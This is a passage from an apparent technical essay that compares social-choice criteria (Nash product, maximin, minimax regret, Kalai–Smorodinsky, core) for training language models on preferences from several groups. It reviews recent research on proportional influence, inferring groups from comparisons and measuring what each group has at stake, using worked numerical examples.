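| Criterion | Probability of a | Level of each of the nine | Level of the one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average welfare | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Nash product of the ten users' utilities | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Maximin, minimax regret or Kalai–Smorodinsky | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Only p = 0.9 is in the core. If p were lower, the nine users could object, because their share of the decision is enough to guarantee a with probability 0.9. If p were higher, the one user could object, because a tenth of the decision is enough to guarantee b with probability 0.1.

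The Nash product gives 0.9 because it has one factor for each person. With n_A users in A and n_B in B, the developer maximises

n_A · ln(9p) + n_B · ln(1 − p)

The maximum is where n_A/p = n_B/(1 − p), so p = n_A/(n_A + n_B), which is A's share of the users. The 9 again has no effect on p, so if A has 40% of the users, p is 0.4. Aziz and colleagues prove the same result for any number of groups, as long as no group likes another group's options.

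When groups both like a compromise, influence by group size can mean always giving that compromise rather than dividing up the responses. Suppose half the users want x, half want z, each response is worth 1 to its supporters and 0 to the others, and a compromise y is worth 0.9 to everyone. Always giving y produces the largest Nash product. Neither half can object, because controlling half of the responses would get its members only 0.5 on average.

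### Why the Nash product is in the core

The proof is short. Let uᵢ* be the utilities at the mixture with the largest product. If the developer moved slightly towards any other mixture, with utilities uᵢ, the sum of the logarithms couldn't rise. Its initial rate of change is the sum of (uᵢ/uᵢ* − 1) over all n people, so

u₁/u₁* + … + uₙ/uₙ* ≤ n

If a coalition S could object by using these other utilities, every member would have uᵢ/uᵢ* ≥ n/|S|, with strict inequality for at least one. The ratios of the |S| members would then add up to more than n, which is impossible. The argument also works when people have graded utilities, such as 9 and 1, rather than simply liking or disliking each option.

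In random simulations with 3 to 20 people and 3 to 20 options, maximizing the Nash product achieved on average 88% to 98% of the highest possible total utility. In the worst single case, it achieved about 70%.

Aziz and colleagues start from a 2005 theorem by Bogomolnaia, Moulin and Richard Stong, which shows that no efficient rule can guarantee individual fair share and also ensure that nobody gains by lying. Leximin is easy to exploit. Suppose one person likes a and b, a second likes only b, and a third likes only c. Leximin divides the time equally between b and c, so the first person is happy half the time. If that person pretends to like only a, each option gets a third of the time, and they are happy for two thirds of it. The Nash product sometimes rewards people for claiming to like more options than they do, although the smallest example Aziz and colleagues report has 36 people.

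Another rule gives each person 1/n of the time and assigns it to whichever of their liked options is most popular with everyone else. No one can gain by lying, and the rule guarantees unanimous fair share, but the resulting mixture can be wasteful.

The comparison with television is limited because a viewer who likes 10% of the programmes can watch those and skip the rest, while a user who asks for help with a resignation letter gets one response. In the example with ten users, the person who wants b has a 90% chance of getting the wrong response to any request. Influence by group size in effect lets a randomly chosen user decide what that person gets. When groups want entirely different things, how much each group stands to gain or lose still doesn't affect its influence, so a small group of poorer students would rarely see the Pell Grant mentioned.

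### Proportional influence from pairwise choices

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, bring influence by numbers to preference training. They define a group as everyone who ranks the same response first. Like Xiao and colleagues, they object that standard training can let a narrow majority decide every response, and they add that a tiny change in the data can reverse the result. They propose four axioms:

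- **Monotonicity:** a response doesn't become less likely when someone ranks it higher.
- **Efficiency:** if everyone prefers one response to another, the policy favours it.
- **Population-proportional alignment:** the probability of each group's favourite is at least α times the group's share of the population, where α is above 0 and 1 is perfect.
- **Population-bounded manipulability:** by misreporting its preferences, a group can't raise the probability of its favourite above a limit that depends on its size.

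Picking a person at random and giving their favourite response satisfies all four perfectly, but the developer would need to know everyone's favourite, which pooled comparisons don't show. For example, if half the people rank three responses x, y, z and the other half rank them z, y, x, every comparison is a tie and y is nobody's favourite. If the two halves instead rank them y, x, z and z, x, y, every comparison is still a tie, but y is the favourite of half the people.

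Kim and colleagues therefore use upper limits on group sizes. People whose favourite is y choose it in every comparison, so their share can't exceed the percentage y gets in its worst comparison. The method makes each response's probability proportional to this limit. With two responses, the limits are the exact shares, so if people split 60–40, the policy gives the responses probabilities of 60% and 40%. In the example with three responses, each limit is 50%, so each response gets a probability of one third.

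They also prove that perfect proportionality conflicts with always choosing a response that beats every other by majority vote, and they add a setting that gradually moves the policy towards that response. For the 60–40 split, raising the setting from 0 to 10 would increase the majority's share of responses from 60% to about 92%.

The first test used 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. Standard RLHF's recommendations beat random ones 78% of the time, but α was 0. The proportional method reached an α of 0.49 and beat random recommendations 60% of the time. Kim and colleagues then tested language models by training a 3-billion-parameter model on simulated preferences between ten colours and on conflicts over the expertise and style of answers. GPT-4.1 made the comparisons. The win rates below are against the untuned model.

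| Preferences | Win rate: proportional | Win rate: DPO | α: proportional | α: DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 61.6% | 85.7% | 0.088 | 0.000 |
| Expertise | 76.1% | 77.0% | 0.143 | 0.132 |
| Style | 84.0% | 84.8% | 0.501 | 0.379 |

An α of 0.088 means that some colour came up less than a tenth as often as it would have in proportion to its number of supporters. That is better than DPO's result but far from proportional. The gain on expertise is also very small. Only the style result is encouraging, since α rose by a third and the win rate barely fell.

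Part of the difficulty may be that the method is sensitive to near-copies of a response. Suppose 60% of people want a and 40% want b, and the model can phrase a in ten equally popular ways. Each phrasing ties with the other nine, so its limit is 50%, while b's limit is 40%. The limits add up to 540%, so scaling them to total 100% cuts b's probability from 40% to about 7%. A language model can phrase almost anything in many ways, so a developer would have to group similar responses before applying the method. Kim and colleagues prove that no method using only pooled comparisons can guarantee an α above 2/M for M responses, so a better formula wouldn't fully solve this.

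Their definition also depends only on first choices. If everyone would be nearly as happy with a compromise as with their first choice, always giving the compromise would be in the core but would have an α of 0.

### Writing a statement that no coalition would reject

*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (Blair and Larson, 2026, presented at AAMAS) applies the core to writing a statement that reflects several people's opinions on an issue. A language model prompted with a person's opinion represents that person, and the person's utility for a statement is the probability that this model would write it.

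A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the possible statements form a tree. The method has three steps:

- It builds the tree and calculates each person's utility for every complete statement.
- It finds the lottery over statements with the largest Nash product, which is therefore in the core.
- It converts the lottery into probabilities for each next token. If statements beginning "go solar" have 50% of the lottery's probability and those beginning "go nuclear" have 30%, then after "go" the next word is "solar" with a probability of 50/80, or 62.5%.

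Blair and Larson checked this on small artificial trees. For each policy, they calculated how much a coalition could improve every member's utility by using its share of the probability separately. No coalition could improve on the Nash policy, however polarised the simulated people were. Coalitions could improve greatly on the policy with the highest total utility, and they could improve more on a uniform policy as polarisation increased. The theory already guarantees the result for the Nash policy, so the poor result for maximising total utility is more informative.

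Real statements have too many possible wordings to list, so Blair and Larson suggest choosing several tokens at a time from a limited set. The lottery is then in the core only relative to the statements considered. Blair and Larson prove that the loss from leaving statements out has no upper limit, so whoever or whatever proposes the candidates keeps a lot of power.

A lottery is also of little use to a group that needs one statement, so Blair and Larson switch to maximin and search for the statement with the best result for the person it fits worst. They measured fit by perplexity, which is lower when the model representing a person predicts the statement better. Averaged over three issues, the worst-off person's perplexity was 2.9 with their best search method, 6.4 when they took the best of four samples, and 9.7 with a prompted version of the Habermas Machine, a system that drafts group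 statements and revises them after criticism. But they evaluated the statements with the same kind of score that the search optimised. In a separate check with 42 people's opinions on abortion, the model's scores only weakly predicted people's ratings of statements, although longer opinions improved the predictions. The researchers recommend using the statements as material for discussion rather than as decisions.

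### Who counts as a group

Every criterion so far assumes a list of groups, which someone has to draw up. MaxMin-RLHF requires the developer to choose the number of groups, while Kim and colleagues let the available responses define the groups. The table shows how much the choice of groups matters for the ten users. In the middle column, the developer lists the nine who want a as two groups, of five and four, with the same wants. In the last column, the five and the four want different versions of a, and each version is worthless to everyone outside the group that wants it.

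| Criterion | Two groups | Same wants, listed separately | Different versions of a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average welfare per user | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Maximin, minimax regret or Kalai–Smorodinsky | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| Nash product with one factor per group | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Nash product with one factor per user | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Each number is the total probability of a across all its versions. A Nash product over groups is the easiest to manipulate, because listing a group twice gives it more influence. Maximin, minimax regret and Kalai–Smorodinsky ignore duplicates but respond to real differences within a group, so a majority can gain by emphasising its internal disagreements. If the Nash product has one factor per user instead, neither kind of split changes the total. Aziz and colleagues call this property decentralisation, meaning that a group is affected by how many people are on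 the other side, but not by what those people want among themselves.

Because leximin ignores duplicates, a person whose views someone else already represents can abstain without changing the outcome. Aziz and colleagues find this unacceptable for budgets and broadcasting, where they think the size of a group should matter, but reasonable when a club has to offer its members important training. A developer could similarly distinguish matters of taste from information that people need. Counting users, however, gives people a reason to create fake accounts, which is easy to do.

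Merging groups can do more harm than splitting them. If the developer treats the nine as one group and uses their average utility, the version that five of them want is worth 5/9 to the group and the other version 4/9. Each criterion in the table would then use only the first version, and the other four would get nothing. Weighting the merged group by its nine members doesn't help, because it makes p = 0.9 and gives all of that to the five. The group's regret doesn't include the loss to the other four either, since the group's optimum already leaves them out.

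## What must be comparable between groups, and what preference data reveal

Once a developer has a list of groups, it needs numbers for how good each response is for each group. The criteria differ in how comparable these numbers must be between groups. The usual training data, people's choices between two responses, provide less information than most of the criteria require.

A utility scale has a zero and a unit, as a temperature scale does. Adding a constant to all of a group's utilities moves the zero, and multiplying them by a positive number changes the unit. Neither change affects which mixtures the group prefers. If changing one group's zero or unit changes which policy a criterion selects, the criterion depends on a comparison between groups.

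The table makes two such changes to B in the running example, with groups of equal size.

| Criterion | Groups must share | Developer must also know | Original p | B's utilities plus 9 | B's utilities times 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average welfare | Unit | Group sizes | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Minimax regret | Unit | Each group's optimum | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.33 |
| Maximin | Unit and zero | Nothing | 0.1 | 1 | 0.67 |
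| Nash product | Nothing | Each group's fallback | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | Nothing | Each group's fallback and optimum | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The general proof of each line replaces every group's utility uᵢ with cᵢuᵢ + kᵢ, where cᵢ is positive. The group's optimum and fallback are also utilities, so they change in the same way.

- Average welfare becomes the average of the cᵢuᵢ plus a constant. The constant is the same for every policy, so the shifts don't matter, but unequal values of cᵢ give some groups extra weight.
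- Regret becomes (cᵢMᵢ + kᵢ) − (cᵢuᵢ + kᵢ) = cᵢRᵢ. The shifts cancel, but unequal values of cᵢ can change which group has the largest regret.
- Maximin compares cᵢuᵢ + kᵢ between groups, so the choice is safe only if every group has the same c and the same k.
- The Nash product is multiplied by c₁ × … × cₙ under every policy, so the best policy stays the same.
- The Kalai–Smorodinsky fraction becomes cᵢ(uᵢ − dᵢ) / cᵢ(Mᵢ − dᵢ), where cᵢ cancels.

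Maximin needs less information if the model has to give the same response every time. The developer then only has to know which group is worse off under each response and how the lowest levels rank across responses, not how far apart the levels are.

### What a shared unit means

It isn't obvious what would make one unit of A's utility equal to one unit of B's. The game theorists Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa remarked that there seems to be no "outside thing" against which to measure both people. Caradonna and Raines (2026) start from this remark in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* and propose that a good provides such a measure, giving people's utilities a shared unit, if adding t units of it to any outcome raises everyone's utility by t.

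Money is the usual candidate for a common scale, but waiting time could also work for an assistant. If getting a response one second sooner were worth the same to every user, whatever the response, a developer could ask how many seconds A would wait to get response a instead of b, and compare the answer with B's. Caradonna and Raines's test only establishes when a planner can justify treating the differences as if they were on one scale. They don't claim that equal waiting times would mean equally strong feelings.

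They also show that Harsanyi's sum of utilities, the sum of utilities scaled from 0 to 1, and the Nash product all add up utilities in a common unit and differ only in which unit they use. Using the Nash product amounts to adding up the logarithms of the gains, so its unit is a proportional increase. "Nothing" in the table therefore means that the developer doesn't have to measure anything across groups, not that the rule is neutral about whose gains matter.

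*A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (2025) views the Nash product more favourably. It questions whether users' private needs fit on a universal scale, and argues that even talking about a trade-off between fairness and efficiency assumes such a scale. The argument is weaker when the developer knows who has more at stake, as in the Pell Grant example.

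### What comparisons leave open

Bradley–Terry probabilities depend only on differences between scores, so comparisons can't determine the shared zero that maximin needs, and a developer who uses maximin has to choose one. Adding 100 to the score of every response to a prompt changes no probability, and the added constant can differ from prompt to prompt and group to group.

The choice of zero can determine the outcome. If the developer sets each group's zero at what it gets from the reference model, any change in the running example puts one group below zero. Maximin then leaves the model unchanged, as Nash bargaining did when the untuned model was the fallback.

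Shirali and colleagues argue for average welfare on the grounds that preference data don't fix a zero point for each group's rewards. They consider rules that combine the groups' rewards for a response into a single score, and require a rule to rank responses the same way for every set of rewards that fits the data. Under mild assumptions, only a weighted sum of the rewards meets this requirement. They conclude that this rules out maximin and the Nash product.

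The conclusion is right for maximin and for a Nash product of raw rewards. But the theorem covers only rules that score a response using only the rewards for that response. Regret also depends on the reward for the group's best response, and a gain on the reward for the fallback. Both are differences between rewards, so the unknown constants cancel, and the theorem doesn't rule out minimax regret or a Nash product of gains over a known fallback.

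The unit is a harder problem for minimax regret. Suppose group i's choices follow

P(y chosen over y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−ηᵢ(uᵢ(y) − uᵢ(y′))))

where ηᵢ measures how consistently the group chooses. The data determine only the product of ηᵢ and the difference in utility. A group that cares a lot but chooses carelessly looks the same as one that cares little and chooses carefully.

In this example, two groups of equal size want different responses and have the same amount at stake. One picks its favourite 95% of the time and the other 70%. The fitted difference between the two responses is ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.94, for the consistent group and ln(0.70/0.30), or about 0.85, for the other, so the consistent group seems to have about 3.5 times as much at stake. The next table shows how often each criterion gives the consistent group's favourite, with each group's less preferred response set to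 0 and used as its fallback.

| Criterion | With the true, equal stakes | With the fitted stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Average welfare | Any share is equally good | 100% |
| Minimax regret | 50% | 78% |
| Maximin | 50% | 22% |
| Nash product or Kalai–Smorodinsky | 50% | 50% |

Minimax regret favours the consistent group because its possible loss looks larger, while maximin favours the inconsistent group because it looks worse off. A group could be inconsistent because its annotators were rushed or working in a second language, or because its members disagree. If 70% of a group always prefer one response and 30% always prefer the other, the fitted difference is again 0.85, regardless of how much each member cares.

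Comparisons can supply all the information that the Nash product and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution need if annotators can judge the fallback, such as a refusal. The developer includes refusals among the responses that each group compares, and the unknown ηᵢ cancels. This is a practical advantage over minimax regret, but the two rules gain it by ignoring both real and spurious differences in stakes.

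### One comparison from each person

So far the developer has known who belongs to which group. Many preference datasets have no group labels, and the developer has to infer the groups from people's choices. If each person makes only one choice between two responses, this can be impossible even with unlimited data.

Chidambaram and colleagues prove it with a population whose two halves have exactly opposite preferences. Suppose a short, a medium and a long summary have lengths of −1, 0 and 1. Half the users value length at 3 per unit and half at −3. In any comparison, one half's preference for the longer summary offsets the other half's preference for the shorter one, so each summary wins 50% of the time, just as it would if nobody cared about length.

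Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. The two have the same average welfare, but the first is better under the Nash product and maximin. If each person makes one comparison, each response wins half the time, as it would if everyone were indifferent between them, so the data can't show whether the choice between them matters.

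Asking each person to pick the best of three responses removes the ambiguity.

| Responses offered | Everyone indifferent | Half want long, half want short |
|---|---|---|
| Short or medium | 50%, 50% | 50%, 50% |
| Medium or long | 50%, 50% | 50%, 50% |
| Short or long | 50%, 50% | 50%, 50% |
| Short, medium or long | 33%, 33%, 33% | 48%, 5%, 48% |

Someone who picks the long summary out of three prefers it to both of the others. The choice therefore gives information about how one person's preferences relate to each other, which separate comparisons by different people do not. Here, almost nobody picks the medium summary, which shows that the population is divided.

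The general theorem comes from a 2012 paper by the economist Jeremy Fox and colleagues, and Chidambaram and colleagues apply it to language models. Each person's reward is a weighted sum of known features of a response, and the weights differ between people. With unlimited users who each make one choice, the data determine the whole distribution of weights under four conditions:

- Each choice is among at least three responses.
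- The features vary enough, in every direction around zero, to separate one kind of preference from another.
- Which responses a person sees doesn't depend on that person's preferences.
- Extreme weights are rare enough for the distribution's averages, variances and higher moments to determine it. Normal and uniform distributions satisfy this.

The theorem assumes that everyone's choices contain the same amount of noise, so a careless person still appears to have weak preferences. It also doesn't supply a shared zero point.

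A developer can instead ask each person for more than one comparison. Chidambaram and colleagues suggest that no finite number of binary choices per person is enough, but they prove this only for one choice per person. In the example with summaries, someone asked twice to choose between the medium and long summaries would give the same answer about 91% of the time if the population were divided, and 50% of the time if it were indifferent. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that two comparisons per person are enough under mild conditions. Learning a particular person's preferences takes far more, because the number of different comparisons has to grow with the number of features.

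Chidambaram and colleagues tested the idea on their simulated personalities, two of which were exact opposites. Each user made one choice. When users chose among three phrases instead of two, the accuracy of the best available model rose from 51.5% to 58.4% for one of the opposites and from 55.0% to 58.4% for the other. For the third personality, it fell from 65.1% to 63.4%. The direction of the gains fits the theory, but a choice among three also gives more information than a choice between two, so part of the gains might have come from the extra information.

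### How much average utility the missing information can cost

Anonymous comparisons don't reliably reveal average welfare either, even though it needs neither a shared zero nor group labels. Gölz and colleagues measure the resulting loss by a method's distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method delivers. They assume utilities lie between 0 and 1 and everyone has the same consistency η.

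They prove that if each person makes one comparison and there are many possible responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(η/2) × (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η))

Nash learning from human feedback achieves exactly this. For RLHF without a KL limit, the proven upper bound is the square of the same expression.

| η | How often people choose a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper bound for RLHF |
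|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The guarantee gets worse as people choose more consistently. When choices are noisy, a preference twice as strong shifts the choice probability nearly twice as much, so counting wins comes close to adding up utilities. When choices are consistent, even a mild preference brings the choice probability close to 100%, and a stronger one can't raise it much further.

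The proof uses a small group with a lot at stake. Suppose η is 5 and about 2.5% of users get a utility of 1 from one special response and nothing from the others. Everyone else gets 0.01 from each of the other responses and nothing from the special one. Every comparison then comes out at 50–50. The special response has about 2.5 times the average utility of any other, but the data don't show which one it is. With many responses, a method can do little better than guess.

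A limit on KL distance from the reference model can make RLHF much worse, with distortion that grows exponentially in η. In the example behind this result, almost all training comparisons involve a popular response that the reference model rarely gives. The reward model learns mainly how the other responses compare with the popular one, and ranks them in the wrong order. The KL limit then prevents the model from switching to the popular response, so training selects the worse of the others. Nash learning keeps its guarantee because it must do well against every policy within the limit, including the best one.

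All these ratios concern the average over the whole population, whereas Brodkey and colleagues define a separate ratio for each group.

Shirali and colleagues show that the average utility across types can be learned if one member of every type judges the same pair of responses. Their method trains only on the pairs where all the types agree. Suppose two groups have opposite favourites, which they choose 95% and 70% of the time. Both pick the first group's favourite in 28.5% of cases and the second group's in 3.5%. The natural logarithm of 28.5/3.5 is 2.10, which equals the total utility difference on the fitted scales, 2.94 − 0.85, apart from rounding.

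The method discards the other 68% of the judgements. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any loss function that trains the policy directly and finds the right answer must discard disagreements in this way. In a test with three simulated types that wanted long, short and medium-length text, the policy's agreement with the true average rose from 67.4% to 71.7%. But the researchers repeated the simulated choices for each pair until the three types agreed, so the method needed more judgements than ordinary training.

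### The sign estimator

In *The Sign Estimator*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) try to recover the average preference from anonymous comparisons without collecting extra data. They first show that when the differences between responses follow a normal distribution, standard training takes a weighted average of people's utilities, giving less weight to confident people, whose choices vary little.

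Their conclusion that training ignores the people who care most overstates the problem, because a person's influence levels off as preferences get stronger instead of disappearing. The weight falls, but the preference it multiplies grows at about the same rate. With a single standard normal feature, someone who values it at 10 per unit has about 1.9 times as much influence as someone who values it at 1, which is far less than ten times.

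The proposed remedy, the sign estimator, changes the loss function. Standard training fits the score to the exact share of people who choose each response. The sign estimator counts only how often the score ranks the chosen response above the rejected one, so it favors scores that put the majority's choice first in every pair. This gives the same ranking as average utility if people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average, because the deviations on either side cancel. The method recovers only the direction of the average preference, not its size.

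Aouad and colleagues tested the new method on 200 simulated people, each created by giving GPT-4o-mini a summary of a real person's survey answers. They measured the angle between the estimated and the true average preference, where 0° is perfect and 90° means no relation. The angle fell from 63° with standard training to 41° with the new method, and the share of comparisons ranked wrongly fell from about 12% to 8%. The new method also beat the clustering procedure from MaxMin-RLHF with two, three or five clusters. The 2026 ICML version, also titled *The Sign Estimator*, reports more accurate predictions on real human feedback as well.

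The simulated people didn't satisfy the symmetry assumption exactly, so the method can tolerate some departure from it. But they didn't disagree much, since their probabilities of choosing a given response differed by 10 percentage points on average.

The assumption fails when a minority has much more at stake than the majority, which is the case that matters most here. Aouad and colleagues give a motivating example in which 70% of people gain 1 from an option and 30% lose a much larger amount, say 10. Standard training favours the option, although its average effect is −2.3. The sign estimator would too, because the option wins about 51% of comparisons. The sign estimator is an improvement when disagreements are roughly balanced, but it can't identify a strongly affected minority, and it doesn't provide the separate utilities needed to compare groups.

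### Ways to measure what is at stake

The easiest remedy is to normalise, for example by scaling each group's utilities from 0 to 1. This corrects the error in the example with consistent and inconsistent groups, where the stakes were equal, but it creates an error whenever the stakes are unequal. Normalising each prompt separately also assumes that every group cares equally about every prompt. If the developer instead divides a group's utilities by the total of its ranges over all prompts, a group with a range of 9 on one prompt and 1 on another ends up with ranges of 0.9 and 0.1. Every group's ranges then add up to 1, but a group can still care more about some prompts than others.

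Ratings have a lowest score and steps that look equal. But using them as utilities, as Brodkey and colleagues do with their coffee ratings, assumes that each step is worth the same to everyone and that the lowest rating means the same level for everyone. Some people rarely give the top score, while others give it for anything acceptable.

In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) ask annotators how much they would pay to replace one response with another. They point out that almost everyone would choose a text without an obvious spelling mistake over the same text with one, and correct medical advice over dangerous advice. A Bradley–Terry model would treat the two improvements as equally important.

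Five annotators made over 25,000 judgements in total and reported that each took only 6–10% longer than a plain choice. The answers seem sensible. One annotator valued replacing an error message with a proper answer about data structures at 6.34, while a slightly more formal explanation of "nuclear family" was valued at 0.13. A model trained on these amounts predicted new ones with 56% less squared error than a model trained on plain choices, so the amounts contain information that plain choices lack. They may still not measure welfare, because the predictions were tested against the amounts themselves and the payments were hypothetical.

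The main difficulty in comparing groups is how to treat differences between annotators. Whitfill and Slocum divide each annotator's amounts by their standard deviation. That suits their purpose of deciding which improvements matter most to a single developer, but it removes any sign that one person has more at stake overall than another. Leaving the amounts in dollars keeps those differences but mixes them with differences in wealth. A student who needs the Pell Grant may be able to offer very little for an answer that mentions it. Caradonna and Raines find little justification for comparing people's welfare in money, and construct an example in which adding up money values reverses the ranking of two tax reforms. People could also exaggerate what they would pay, since they don't have to pay it.

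Response times provide information about preferences without asking people extra questions. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues show that recording how long each choice takes can make the population's average preference identifiable. They use a drift-diffusion model, in which a person gathers evidence until it favours one option clearly enough, so strong preferences lead to quick decisions. In practice, people also differ in reading speed and caution, so a slow reader could look indifferent.

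A developer who wants to use minimax regret could combine ordinary comparisons with a common reference point. Suppose annotators sometimes choose between two identical responses, one of which arrives ten seconds sooner. If the consistent group picks the faster one 73% of the time and the inconsistent group 57%, the fitted values of ten seconds are about 0.99 and 0.28. Dividing the fitted stakes of 2.94 and 0.85 by these values gives about 3 for both groups, so each would wait about 30 seconds for its favourite response. Minimax regret would then correctly split the responses evenly. The developer would have to defend the assumption that ten seconds is worth the same to both groups. This method also supplies only a shared unit, so a developer using maximin would still have to judge when two groups are equally badly off.

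## When one group's best outcome is extreme

A developer who has measured both groups' stakes on one scale still has to decide how much a very large stake should count. To see how the criteria differ, suppose response a is worth M to group A instead of 9, with the rest of the running example unchanged. Response b is still worth 1 to group B, and both fallbacks are still 0.

A's level is then Mp and B's is 1 − p. Maximin makes the levels equal:

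Mp = 1 − p, which gives p = 1/(1 + M)

Minimax regret makes the regrets equal:

M(1 − p) = p, which gives p = M/(1 + M)

Nash bargaining and Kalai–Smorodinsky still give p = 1/2, because changing M only rescales A's utility, and neither criterion depends on the scale.

| M | Maximin: p | Levels (A, B) | Minimax regret: p | Levels (A, B) | Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky: p | Levels (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
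| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.9, 0.9 | 0.9 | 8.1, 0.1 | 0.5 | 4.5, 0.5 |
| 99 | 0.01 | 0.99, 0.99 | 0.99 | 98.01, 0.01 | 0.5 | 49.5, 0.5 |

Suppose M rises from 9 to 99 because the developer has improved response a. Under maximin, each group gains only 0.09, and average utility is 2% of the highest possible average. Under minimax regret, A gains about 90 and B loses nine tenths of its already low utility, although B's own responses have not changed. Under the other two criteria, A's utility is eleven times what it was and B's stays the same.

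B's small stake limits both maximin and minimax regret. The lowest level can't exceed 1, because B can't get more than that. The largest regret never has to exceed 1 either, because the developer can give *a* every time, which leaves B with a regret of only 1.

### Adding a compromise

The contrast is smaller if the model can also give a good compromise. Let M be 9 again, and add a response c that is worth 8.1 to A (90% of A's optimum) and 0.4 to B (40% of B's).

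| Criterion | Gives a | Gives c | Gives b | Levels before (A, B) | Levels with c (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | 0% | 11% | 89% | 0.9, 0.9 | 0.93, 0.93 |
| Minimax regret | 23% | 77% | 0% | 8.1, 0.1 | 8.31, 0.31 |
| Nash product | 0% | 83% | 17% | 4.5, 0.5 | 6.75, 0.5 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 0% | 67% | 33% | 4.5, 0.5 | 5.4, 0.6 |

Under minimax regret, the developer no longer gives b. Giving c every time would leave A with a regret of 0.9 and B with 0.6, so the developer mixes in some of a until both regrets are about 0.69. B's level triples but is still low. Under maximin, the developer rarely gives the compromise, c, because B needs b most of the time for its level to match A's.

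Nash bargaining and Kalai–Smorodinsky no longer give the same policy. Nash bargaining gives A the whole benefit of the compromise, while Kalai–Smorodinsky raises both groups from 50% to 60% of their optimum. Always giving a still maximises average welfare, since a is worth 9 in total and c is worth 8.5.

More extreme stakes can again reduce how often the compromise is used. If a is worth 99 to A and c still gives A 90% of that, minimax regret uses c only about 10% of the time, because A now loses 9.9 units under c, while B has only 1 unit at stake. Maximin uses c about 1% of the time. The shares under the other two criteria don't change.

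### A group that no policy can serve well

A group's best outcome can also be extremely low. Suppose the model handles A's language badly, and the developer must choose between a policy that gives A 10 and B 90 and one that gives A 12 and B 60. Maximin selects the second policy because the worse-off group, A, gets 12 instead of 10. Minimax regret selects the first because it leaves A only 2 units below its best outcome, while the second would leave B 30 units below its own.

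Allowing a mix of the two policies changes little. Minimax regret uses the first policy about 94% of the time, and maximin still always uses the second. If both groups' fallbacks are 0, the Nash product always selects the first policy, and Kalai–Smorodinsky uses it two thirds of the time, which gives each group 89% of its optimum.

As with Savage's ladder, the objection to maximin is that it considers only the worst case. A is the worst-off group under every policy, so B's interests never count. Puppe and Schlag studied this problem for unknown states and found that Milnor's axioms lead to maximin only if the states' possible payoffs overlap. If some states always have lower payoffs than all the others, a rule that ignores those bad states also satisfies the axioms. In the example, A's levels run from 10 to 12 and B's from 60 to 90, so they don't overlap.

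Ignoring a badly served group would be hard to defend, even though ignoring a hopeless state may be sensible. Minimax regret doesn't ignore such a group. If the choice were between (10, 90) and (20, 85), it would select the second, because A would gain 10 and B would lose only 5. But it gives A no extra weight for being much worse off. With two groups, two policies and no mixing, minimax regret always selects the policy with the higher total.

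### Responses that nobody would choose

The next example has no mixing, and both fallbacks are 0. The developer first chooses between x, worth 12 to A and 8 to B, and y, worth 9 to A and 14 to B. All four criteria select y. The developer then discovers z, which is worth 22 to A and nothing to B.

| | Levels (A, B) | Largest regret without z | Largest regret with z | Smallest fraction of optimum without z | Smallest fraction with z |
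|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 12, 8 | 6 | 10 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| y | 9, 14 | 3 | 13 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| z | 22, 0 | – | 14 | – | 0 |

None of the criteria selects z, but adding it raises A's optimum from 12 to 22, which makes minimax regret and Kalai–Smorodinsky switch from y to x. Maximin still selects y, whose lowest level is 9, compared with 8 for x and 0 for z. The Nash product also still selects y, with a product of 126, compared with 96 for x and 0 for z.

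If the developer could mix responses, z would become relevant. Giving y three quarters of the time and z the rest of the time would be worth 12.25 to A and 10.5 to B, which is better for both than x.

In 1954, the statistician Herman Chernoff objected that minimax regret sometimes violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, as Manski explains in *Statistical Decision Theory for Treatment Choice*. Under this principle, if y is better than x, the discovery of a third option that nobody will use shouldn't make x better than y.

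One reply is that the best available result is relevant information. Manski (2019), in *Econometrics for Decision Making*, describes the minimax regret choice as the one "uniformly nearest to optimal". If the optimum changes, the option nearest to it may change too. Nehring (2016) argues more generally that robust choice under uncertainty depends on context and can legitimately violate the usual consistency conditions. Stoye uses violations of independence to identify when a person regards the probabilities as unclear.

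These replies help less when the developer knows the groups and their utilities, because no uncertainty is left to guard against. The argument then has to be that A can complain about getting 9 when the developer could have given it 22. That complaint has some force if z shows that the model has been serving A badly. It is weaker if giving A 22 requires giving B nothing, since A could hardly have expected a fair developer to do that.

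The Nash product avoids the problem only if the fallbacks don't depend on the options. Suppose the developer uses the engineering default described earlier, in which a party's fallback is its worst result under any efficient option. With only x and y available, the fallbacks are 9 for A and 8 for B, so x and y tie with a product of gains of 0. Adding z lowers B's fallback to 0. The product for x is then 3 × 8 = 24, while the products for y and z are 0, so x wins.

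### Needs, tastes and harmful wants

Whether a large M should count depends on the reason for it. Suppose A's members take a medicine that interacts dangerously with another. Response a warns them, and response b is a shorter answer without the warning. A has 99 units at stake and B has 1. Under minimax regret, the model gives the warning 99% of the time, which seems nearly right. Under Nash bargaining and Kalai–Smorodinsky, it gives the warning only half the time. This is the same problem as in the Pell Grant example.

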